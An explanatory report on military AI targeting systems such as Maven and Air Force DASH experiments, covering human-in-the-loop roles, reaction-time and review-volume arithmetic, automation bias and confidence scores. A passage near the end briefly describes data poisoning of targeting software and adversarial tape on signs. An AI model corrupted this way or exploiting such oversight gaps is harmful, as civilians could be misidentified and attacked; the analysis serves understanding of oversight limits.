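# Weapons that process data faster than people, and the trust their operators must place in them

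## What does it mean to rely on a weapon that works faster than a person?

Armed forces use weapons and targeting software that detect and sort possible targets, and in some cases strike them, faster than the people in charge can follow. At an air-defence post, for example, a radar picks up an object, and the software compares its speed, height and course with stored profiles and marks it on the operator's screen as an incoming missile. The operator has a few seconds to accept or reject that identification. Her screen shows a symbol and a track, but not how the software identified the object. She has no time to identify it herself, so she must either rely on the software or reject its identification without knowing that it is wrong. Her battery may fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft if she accepts a wrong identification, and a missile may reach the people she is protecting if she rejects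 a correct one.

Intelligence officers far from any missile face a similar pressure when they review proposed targets that software has compiled from intercepted calls, drone video and satellite images. Most of the entries could wait an hour without harm, but there are several hundred of them, and more will be added the next day.

### The machines and their place in the targeting cycle

The air-defence battery is an *autonomous weapon system* if its crew lets it fire by itself. Such a system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced when the department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. The department's definition explicitly includes weapons that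 an operator can override. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. The person who launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, and the drone's sensors and software determine which radar it hits.

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The closest is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where a United Nations group of governmental experts in Geneva provisionally characterises them as combinations of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group spent two years debating whether to include "identify". It gave much less attention to what "select" means, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, although selection separates an autonomous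 weapon from software that advises a person. News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states gave the experts two more years but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. Some classifications even count landmines as autonomous weapons, according to Blanchard and Bruun's (2025) comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Diplomats are worried about a newer development, machine learning that would let weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

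The officer at the desk works with a *decision support system*, software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. It may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (estimate where a column of troops will go) or prescribe (propose a target or a weapon). For example, software may compare a man's movements and contacts with those of suspected fighters and put him on a list if they are similar. That entry is a *target nomination*, a proposal to attack a particular object or person. People make nominations too. Armed forces used decision support long before the recent advances in AI, and much of it ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. Current systems use statistical learning, including large language models, and can combine many more sources.

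Both kinds of machine are used in the *targeting cycle*, the steps from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack, which soldiers also call the kill chain. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense it to four phases. In an attack on an ammunition depot, for example, a commander first decides to cut off the enemy artillery's supplies. Second, her staff identify the depot and choose a suitable munition. Third, an aircraft finds the depot and strikes it. Fourth, analysts compare images from before and after the strike. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs go back and forth between them. An autonomous weapon acts only in the third phase. Decision support can be used in any of the four, though Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting the overall goals more an aspiration than a fact.

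This difference in position changes how an error causes harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person can catch the error, but how reliably she does so depends a great deal on how long she has to check the output.

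### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot attack until that person approves, and *on the loop* when the machine attacks unless the person stops it. The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can have either role, depending on the mode. In manual mode, the system detects and selects the target and an operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself and the crew can only interrupt it. *Out of the loop* means that nobody takes part between activation and strike. Ukrainian intelligence has described the Russian V2U this way. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it can reportedly carry out the whole sequence when jamming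 has cut the radio link.

The Patriot doesn't fit neatly into either autonomous weapons or decision support, because the same hardware can work as either. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the label must depend on how the system is used. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril are a similar case. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The operator has that role because of an order, which another order could reverse.

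A target that a person chose can change before the weapon reaches it. Under the American rules, a *semi-autonomous* weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks in the area, it is doubtful whether a person selected them in any useful sense.

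The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not require a human in the loop, though officials often speak as if American policy did. Horowitz (2025) calls the requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The department instead asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. An April 2026 revision of the doctrine on how American forces choose targets had already envisaged a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.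 A Pentagon official responded that the department always keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

### Reaction speed and volume

A weapon can be faster than its operator in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is *reaction speed*, which matters when a single event, such as a missile's arrival, happens before a person can respond. The time left for judgement is the missile's flight time after detection, minus the time the system needs to establish a track and the time the interceptor needs to reach its target. In an invented but plausible example, a missile that radar detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, and in under 17 if it travels at 900. After the two subtractions, the operator may have a few seconds to decide, or none.

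When a person has no time to intervene, approval and veto are both useless. A supervisor may have a stop button, but the engagement is over before she understands what there is to stop. People can then exercise judgement only beforehand, by deciding which types of object the weapon may attack, over what area and for how long. Blanchard and Bruun describe these as generalised decisions, which the weapon turns into particular ones during the attack. Whoever makes them must try to foresee the situations the weapon will meet, but will never foresee them all.

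The desk officer's problem is *volume*, because there are more data and nominations than people can read. An officer who reviews 60 nominations in a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each. If new software raises the number to 600 and nobody hires more officers, she has one minute. She faces no incoming missile, and each attack still formally requires her approval. But in one minute she can hardly open the source images or call someone who knows the district, as she could in ten. Her approval is also a point at which the attacking side applies international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires it to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person in this position can become a "passive approver".

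Software that ranks and filters reports also determines which ones the officer never sees. The officer has a minute to check a wrong entry on the list, but no chance to check a report that the filter dropped, even if that report would have cleared the man on line 212.

The two pressures often occur together. The US directive waives its special senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the weapons target objects rather than people. A time-critical attack leaves the operator too few seconds to decide. A saturation attack combines that shortage of time with volume, because so many missiles or drones arrive at once that the defenders cannot deal with each in turn. The distinction still matters when someone proposes a remedy, since more reviewers or a shorter list would help the officer at her desk but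 not the operator with a missile on her screen.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

Discussing fast weapons requires separate words for trusting a machine and using it, which people ordinarily treat as the same. *Trust* is the belief that the machine will perform. *Reliance* is acting on the machine's output, with or without that belief.

Some operators rely on a machine because they are instructed to. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots take off by catapult from American aircraft carriers. They keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the right angle for clearing the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. They therefore rely on the computer during takeoff whether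 or not they trust it.

The air-defence operator relies on her system in much the same way, but with less reason for confidence. A navy can repeat catapult launches under conditions it largely controls, whereas an attacker tries to make the radar picture misleading. The operator may know this and doubt the system, yet still act on its output because no alternative is fast enough. A high approval rate therefore proves little about what operators believe. A crew that accepts 98 identifications out of 100 may trust the system too easily, have good grounds to think it reliable, or lack the time to check. For the same reason, training that makes the crew more sceptical may not change what they do.

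Where operators do have room to choose, the aim is *calibrated trust*, which means trust that matches the machine's reliability in the current conditions. This is difficult because AI systems tend to fail in conditions they were not designed for, so a score from a test range may not hold in a city. Even a score that holds can mislead when few objects are hostile. Suppose that software correctly classifies 95 per cent of hostile objects and 95 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 out of 2,000 objects are hostile, the software raises the alarm on 95 of those and on 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. An operator with calibrated trust would therefore give any single alarm an even chance of being right, although the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy.

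Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, or missing a danger because the machine raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice although it is correct, or although the machine is known to be more reliable than one's own judgement. Experiments can test which is more common among military operators. Accepting a wrong output is automation bias only if other available information contradicts it, as when an operator accepts that an object is a missile although her second screen shows it transmitting an airliner's code. If she had nothing else to go on, her mistake was not caused by bias, and training against bias would not have prevented it. She lacked an *independent check*, which uses information or reasoning other than what produced the machine's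 output. An observer on a hill with binoculars can provide one if his report arrives in time, but a colleague looking at the same symbol on the same screen cannot.

### Three positions

People who accept this description of the problem disagree about what to make of it. One position is that reliance is a military necessity. The revised American targeting doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Another position, which Kahn takes, is that reliance is manageable if armed forces train their people and design and test their systems with human weaknesses in mind. A third is that reliance leaves humans in control only in name. The Diplomatic Insight's *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap*, a commentary on the US campaign against Iran, questions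 whether humans had real control over strikes they authorised under time pressure on an algorithm's recommendation. The same institution can share concerns from more than one position, as the American doctrine also cautions commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

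## How much faster are the machines, and at which tasks?

All three positions share the premise that the machines are faster, but how much faster depends on the task. The machines are about a second faster when a person only has to react, and many minutes faster when she has to work out a plan.

### What people can do in a few seconds

People react fastest when they know what is coming. An adult who waits for a lamp and presses a button when it lights needs about a quarter of a second. If there are several lamps, each with its own button, she takes longer because she must first tell which one is lit. Her reaction time is roughly *a* + *b* log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of equally likely lamps, *a* is the quarter of a second and *b* is usually between a tenth and a fifth of a second. Psychologists call this Hick's law. Eight lamps add three times *b*, so she still responds within a second.

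But laboratory volunteers are rested, expect the signal and know what it means. Drivers who must take over from an automated car commonly need several seconds, because they have to look up and work out what the traffic is doing. Planning takes longer still. In two US Air Force experiments in 2025, crews needed about 16 and 19 minutes to draw up options for a simulated battle. An air-defence operator may therefore need far longer to work out whether to fire than to press the button, which she can do almost at once.

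### A missile's flight time, divided up

This example is invented, but its numbers are realistic. A warship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until the missile comes over the horizon, at a distance of about 4.1 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres, where *h* is the antenna's height and *m* the missile's, both in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 3, the distance is about 25 kilometres. The missile then needs 83 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres a second, or 29 seconds at 850.

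The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose their interceptor must meet the missile at least 3 kilometres out, so that the wreckage does not hit the ship. The interceptor takes 2 seconds to launch and 3 more to fly that distance. The radar and its software need 6 seconds to establish a steady track and another 4 to compare it with stored profiles.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
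| Time until it reaches the ship | 83 s | 29 s |
| Time until it is 3 km away | 73 s | 26 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's launch and flight | 68 s | 21 s |
| After also subtracting tracking and identification | 58 s | 11 s |
| Left for a person if the ship keeps time for a second shot | 48 s | none |

The last row matters because interceptors can miss. To leave time for a second shot, the first must hit the missile farther from the ship, which takes a longer flight. If the crew needs 3 seconds to see that the first shot missed, they must fire that shot within about 6 seconds of detecting the fast missile. The system hasn't finished identifying the missile by then, so even a fully automatic ship gets only one shot.

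Automation still helps with that one shot. The interceptor meets the fast missile about 8 kilometres out if the ship fires as soon as the software identifies it, but at 3 kilometres, with no margin, if an operator uses her full 11 seconds. Earlier detection would help her more than faster software. An aircraft that spotted the missile 100 kilometres away would give the ship 118 seconds.

### How software turns sensor data into a ranked list

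When the difficulty is the volume of data, the gap between machines and people is so large that comparing their speeds can mislead. Without machines, nobody would look at much of the data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites. At that rate, Maxar's customers would need about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year to keep up. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026) that his forces often left information "on the floor" for lack of analysts.

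The US military's main tool for this work is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and supports targeting. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, including satellites, drones and radar.

The first task is detection. A computer-vision model, trained on thousands of images that people have labelled, searches each new image for similar patterns. It puts a box around a likely match, with a label such as "tank" and usually a score for how strong the match is. In Maven the box is yellow. Lowering the minimum score needed for a box catches more of the real tanks but also mislabels more tractors as tanks.

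*Data fusion* then combines reports from different sensors. The software first decides which reports concern the same object, typically by predicting where a known object should be and checking whether the new report is close enough. It then merges the positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Suppose a radar puts a truck 400 metres along a road, with a typical error of 30 metres, and a drone puts it at 430 metres, with a typical error of 10. The textbook method weights each report by one over the square of its error, so the drone counts nine times as much as the radar. The merged position is 427 metres, with an error of about 9.5 metres, smaller than either sensor's. But if the sensors detected two different trucks, the merged position is wrong, even though it looks more precise than either report.

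The software can also compare the object with stored records, such as known enemy units, the positions of friendly forces and civilian areas. If a record is outdated, the match will be too, even if the image is new.

The last task is ranking the options. A simple method removes the impossible ones, then scores each of the rest by multiplying each relevant quantity by a weight and adding the results. People choose which factors to count, and any factor they leave out has no effect on the order. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a given strike, and its users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can also list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

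Since late 2024, analysts have also been able to use large language models. An analyst can ask a question in ordinary English, and the model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. According to Klare, the combined system can go through damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. GZERO Media (2026) reports that, according to Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, the models raised the number of targets processed each day from about 1,000 to 5,000. CSIS cites an unnamed official in her book for a fivefold gain in speed. Neither account defines "processing" a target, which may involve much less than having a person check it. The first of these models was Anthropic's Claude. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance,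 and has recruited other companies. What users had learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to its replacements.

Much of the speed comes from automating clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, said in March 2026 that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are surely rough, but if they are nearly right, software that gathered the data instantly would make the whole job about 33 times faster and still leave analysts as much time as before for each case. The danger to judgement begins when commanders also want the analysis done faster.

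### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American rapid-deployment force that has developed the system since 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that about 20 people in the corps could match the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff that the US military used for urgent targets in the Iraq war. Many in the military regard that cell as the most efficient in American history.

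Probasco works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. She mainly wanted to learn how the corps and about two dozen companies had built the system. A later paper, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), attributes the staffing result to an analysis that CSET carried out with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

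In the exercises, soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The early rounds are simulations, and in the last ones the units fire live ammunition at practice targets. The corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, described the original task more narrowly in MeriTalk (2024), as using software to search surveillance images of a wide area and pass possible targets digitally to a shooter.

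The comparison is between a war, in which the 2003 cell faced an enemy who hid and moved among civilians, and an exercise, in which the corps fired at targets its own side had set up. Probasco gives the size of each staff, but not how many targets each handled or got wrong. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the AI. Before Maven, army artillery staffs had no easy access to satellite images and passed much of their information by hand. A shared database and digital messages would have saved many of those 2,000 people work even without a model that recognises tanks.

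The result has also changed in the retelling. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Maven cut the *time* needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Probasco's figures show a hundredfold cut in people, and a staff of 20 that matches a staff of 2,000 may be no faster.

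Maven's first trial, in August 2020, went poorly, but by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it. Soldiers were less impressed than one would expect from the headline figure. Cogbill gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

Army leaders hope to go much further, with a unit making 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is ample time to react but very little to investigate.

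Planning air strikes is still far slower. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a standard cycle of 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the day on which aircraft fly. Planners must match each target with a weapon, the weapon with an aircraft, and the aircraft with a crew, escorts and tankers. Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 of those hours. Planners have recently done most of the coordination in spreadsheets and slides that soon become inconsistent with one another. The two researchers think that decision support could greatly shorten the cycle, but the system they propose does not exist yet. They expect access to data, which individual units keep in their own formats, to be a bigger obstacle than the software.

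### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers write software for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews then try the software in a simulation.

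In the first event, in April 2025, the crews ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that they made decisions "seven-fold" faster with the software. Because the crews used the software second, practice may explain part of the gain.

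For the second event, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team wrote software that chose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the timings in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three.

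These numbers give different speed-ups depending on what is measured. The software reached an answer 120 times faster than the crews. Per option, it was 400 times faster, taking 0.8 seconds against their 320, and this is the figure in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, claimed only a sixteen-fold gain in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). His figure may include the time people spent choosing. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. That is the useful comparison for a commander, but the account gives only the software's own time, under ten seconds,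 and not how long the crews took with its help.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans during a battle, so crews depend on the software's ranking. The software made errors about as often as people did. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude said the software might, for example, propose a heat-seeking weapon when clouds would block its sensor. He blamed the two-week schedule for some of the errors and expected later versions to take such conditions into account.

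The software did best in the third event, in September 2025, when it had to produce whole courses of action, such as for an airstrike or for protecting a disabled navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, by Henley, reports that the software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's plans.

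The machine was probably both faster and better on this task, but these figures compare the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, with the human participants in general, at 48 per cent. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under stress people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the written guidance for its software. The data were unclassified stand-ins, and organisers introduced the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

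Real wars also confront people with problems they have not trained for, and software has an advantage there because it does not forget details. Clean data are less dependable in war, since an enemy will try to jam and deceive the sensors that supply them. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

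In May 2026, Air Force crews used three tools in sequence, one to identify objects, one to match them with weapons and one to produce courses of action. A captain who took part said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force was still analysing the data at the time. Errors accumulate in such a sequence. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

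After the latest DASH experiment, the Air Force reported on the crews' workload and on how well airmen and members of the Space Force worked together. The summary, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), contains no new figures for speed or validity.

### Faster is not more accurate

DASH tested planning against targets that the scenario had already supplied. Recognising targets is a different skill, and software has a much weaker public record at it. According to Pentagon figures reported in 2024, analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

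Those figures are now out of date. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, but it gives no accuracy rate, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer one. A rate of 60 per cent also does not show whether the software mostly missed tanks or mostly reported tanks that were not there, and only the second error puts a bystander in danger.

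The drop in accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings probably matters more than any single rate. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble. Developers can retrain a model for new conditions, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and training a single algorithm may take 10,000 correctly labelled images. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse and got its developers to improve it.

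AI has, however, raised the accuracy of Ukraine's small attack drones from between 30 and 50 per cent to around 80 per cent, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. That is a large gain if the figures hold, but strike accuracy measures only whether a drone hits what it aims at, which may be the wrong vehicle. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point is more cautious about recognition, saying that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects "at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy".

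An army may still prefer the less accurate machine because it can identify more objects correctly in total. Suppose that sensors pick up 5,000 objects in a day and the analysts have time for only 500. At the old Maven accuracy rates of 84 per cent for analysts and 60 per cent for software, the analysts identify 420 objects correctly and 80 wrongly, while the software sorts all 5,000 and gets 3,000 right and 2,000 wrong. The software greatly helps a commander who is short of targets, provided that somebody can find the errors. But if the analysts spend their day checking the software's labels and still have time for only 500, the other 4,500 go unchecked, and about 1,800 of those are wrong.

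## Why can operators not check the output in the time they have?

The analysts in that example had time for 500 of the day's 5,000 labels. If they spread the same hours over all 5,000, each label would get a tenth of the attention. More time would help them catch some errors, but a reviewer with a whole hour for one target will still miss a mistake if she can consult only the records the software used.

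### Minutes per nomination

The average time for a check is a simple division:

minutes per nomination = reviewers × minutes available ÷ nominations

Suppose a headquarters staffs ten review desks around the clock, giving it 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, the reviewers have 14.4 minutes for each. If it produces 10,000, they have about 86 seconds.

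Even these figures overstate the time reviewers have. Filling ten desks day and night takes at least 30 people in eight-hour shifts, and the formula leaves no time for meals, briefings or second looks at a nomination. Nominations also come in bursts. If half of the 1,000 arrive in the first two hours of an offensive, the reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each. They can let some wait, but a nominated vehicle may drive off in the meantime.

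A reviewer with 14.4 minutes can examine the source image, compare the building with records of protected sites and go through recent drone video with a colleague. With 86 seconds, she can check little more than the desk officer can in one minute. The headquarters could restore the 14.4 minutes by staffing 100 desks, which takes at least 300 people. A large army can spare them, but it would lose much of the staff saving that made the software attractive.

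Extra staff are no use at an air-defence post. In an April 2026 policy paper, the American advocacy group ARI estimates that people need about three seconds to roughly grasp a situation and understand little more after about seven. The estimate is based partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers take in a road scene. The operator in the missile example had at most 11 seconds against the faster missile. On these figures, she had time to understand what her screen showed, but not to check it. Drivers see the road itself, but the operator sees a symbol produced by software, and looking at it for longer will not tell her whether it is right.

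### How many errors get past the reviewers

Less time per check usually means that reviewers catch fewer errors. The number they let through is

errors that pass = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of nominations, *e* the machine's error rate and *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch. If *e* is 5 per cent, 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers who catch half of them let 25 pass. Now suppose that the volume rises to 10,000 and that the hurried reviewers catch only 10 per cent. Of 500 errors, 450 pass. Ten times the volume has led to eighteen times the errors.

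These values are illustrative. Armed forces do not appear to publish *c* for any targeting staff, and it may fall less steeply than it does here. A commander could also overlook the change. If the reviewers approve every correct nomination, the share of errors among approved targets rises only from 2.6 to 4.5 per cent, which may look tolerable.

A US Navy experiment gives some idea of *c* when operators are not rushed. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 formally trained active-duty personnel who searched sonar scans of the sea floor for dangerous objects. Software marked likely targets, but it missed some and marked some harmless objects, as the real system does. Participants had up to three hours per session and needed less than two on average. They still accepted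 between 21 and 27 per cent of the false marks, so *c* was 73 to 79 per cent. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct marks. When rested, they found about 79 per cent of the targets with or without the software.

The correct marks that a reviewer rejects matter because *c* means little by itself. A reviewer who tossed a coin would catch half of all errors but also reject half of the correct marks. People who cannot check an answer do little better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers rejected 46 per cent of the wrong ones and 40 per cent of the right ones.

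*c* also depends on how readily people follow a machine's advice, which Kahn and colleagues tested on West Point cadets, and on how common the errors are. People miss a target more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets quadrupled when the proportion of bags with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in a set of breast scans where 1 per cent showed cancer, although clinicians found the same cancers in a set where half did.

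Looking for one bad nomination in a hundred from software is similar to searching suitcases for a rare item. Suppose that reviewers miss 10 per cent of errors when half of the nominations are wrong, and 40 per cent when one in a hundred is wrong. Out of 1,000 nominations, they would miss 50 errors with the less accurate software and 4 with the more accurate. The more accurate software is still far safer, but the reviewers add less to its safety. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly argues that, in civilian uses such as loans and court decisions, organisations use AI only where it is very good at the task, so its overseers find the remaining errors very hard to detect.

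### When the reviewer and the machine share their evidence

Suppose that a targeting database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers left two years ago and a clinic has since moved in. The software matches a new satellite image to the record, finds the right roof at the right coordinates and nominates the building as a target. A reviewer who compares the roof and coordinates with the record will also find that they match, even if she spends a week checking. A telephone call to someone in the town, or a few hours of video of people going in and out, would give her a chance of finding the mistake because both are independent of the record.

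Shared evidence therefore limits *c*. If 40 per cent of the machine's errors come from records that the reviewers also use, the reviewers can catch at most 60 per cent, however long they take, so at least 20 of 50 errors will pass. A second reviewer does not raise that limit unless she has other evidence. Reviewers who study the same data also tend to miss the same errors. If each of two reviewers catches half of the errors, in the worst case they catch only half between them, compared with three quarters if their misses were independent.

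Reviewers cannot always tell when several pieces of evidence come from the same source. A nomination may list an informant's report, along with an analyst's summary and a database entry that both go back to the same informant. A reviewer who took these for three independent sources would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe software that estimates the harm to civilians near each proposed target. They warn that corrupt or outdated data can lead directly to a mistaken attack even when a person remains formally in control. The estimate does not protect against this if it relies on the same data, because software that mistakes a clinic for a barracks will leave the patients out of its estimate.

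An enemy can also introduce errors on purpose. In *data poisoning*, someone tampers with the training data so that the software learns, for example, to label a certain civilian vehicle as military. ARI argues that neither the operator nor the system could detect this in real time. That seems too strong when the reviewer can see the original picture, because a person can still recognize a bus that the software has mislabeled. ARI also describes experiments in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made software classify it as a speed limit sign, a mistake few drivers would make.

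A reviewer who can open the picture can therefore use it to check the label independently, but not to check the picture's own date or location. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists several conditions that make oversight fail even when a human is still present, including lack of access to the underlying data, haste, and a workplace that rewards speed over verification.

Reviewers can also check an answer against what they already know. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, some participants said they knew the solution to a problem before they saw the machine's answer. When they saw the answer without an explanation, they correctly judged whether it was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who said they could not solve the problem. There were few such cases, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is large. An officer who has served in a district may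 likewise recognise the clinic at once. But if the software nominates targets across a country, most reviewers will not know most of the places.

### What confidence scores and explanations leave out

A reviewer with several hundred entries has to choose which to check, and the obvious guide is the confidence score that many systems attach to each output. To use the score well, she needs to know what it measures.

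A typical image classifier first gives the picture a raw score for each category it has learned. It then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The share for category *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the raw score for that category and the sum covers all categories. Suppose that a classifier knows only missile launchers and lorries, and that it receives a picture of a mobile crane. The crane is neither, but the classifier must still divide the 100 per cent between the two. If the long arm produces a raw score of 5 for "launcher" and 2 for "lorry", the reviewer sees "launcher, 95 per cent". The developers can add a category for everything else, but they cannot collect examples of everything else to train it on.

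Developers can also test whether the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that outputs scored 90 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time. But the result holds only for data like the test data. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 such outputs were right on the test range. If the enemy then changes its camouflage, perhaps only 600 are right, and the screen may still show 90 per cent for each. ARI warns that a model moved to unfamiliar terrain, where Maven's accuracy fell, can still give high scores to wrong outputs.

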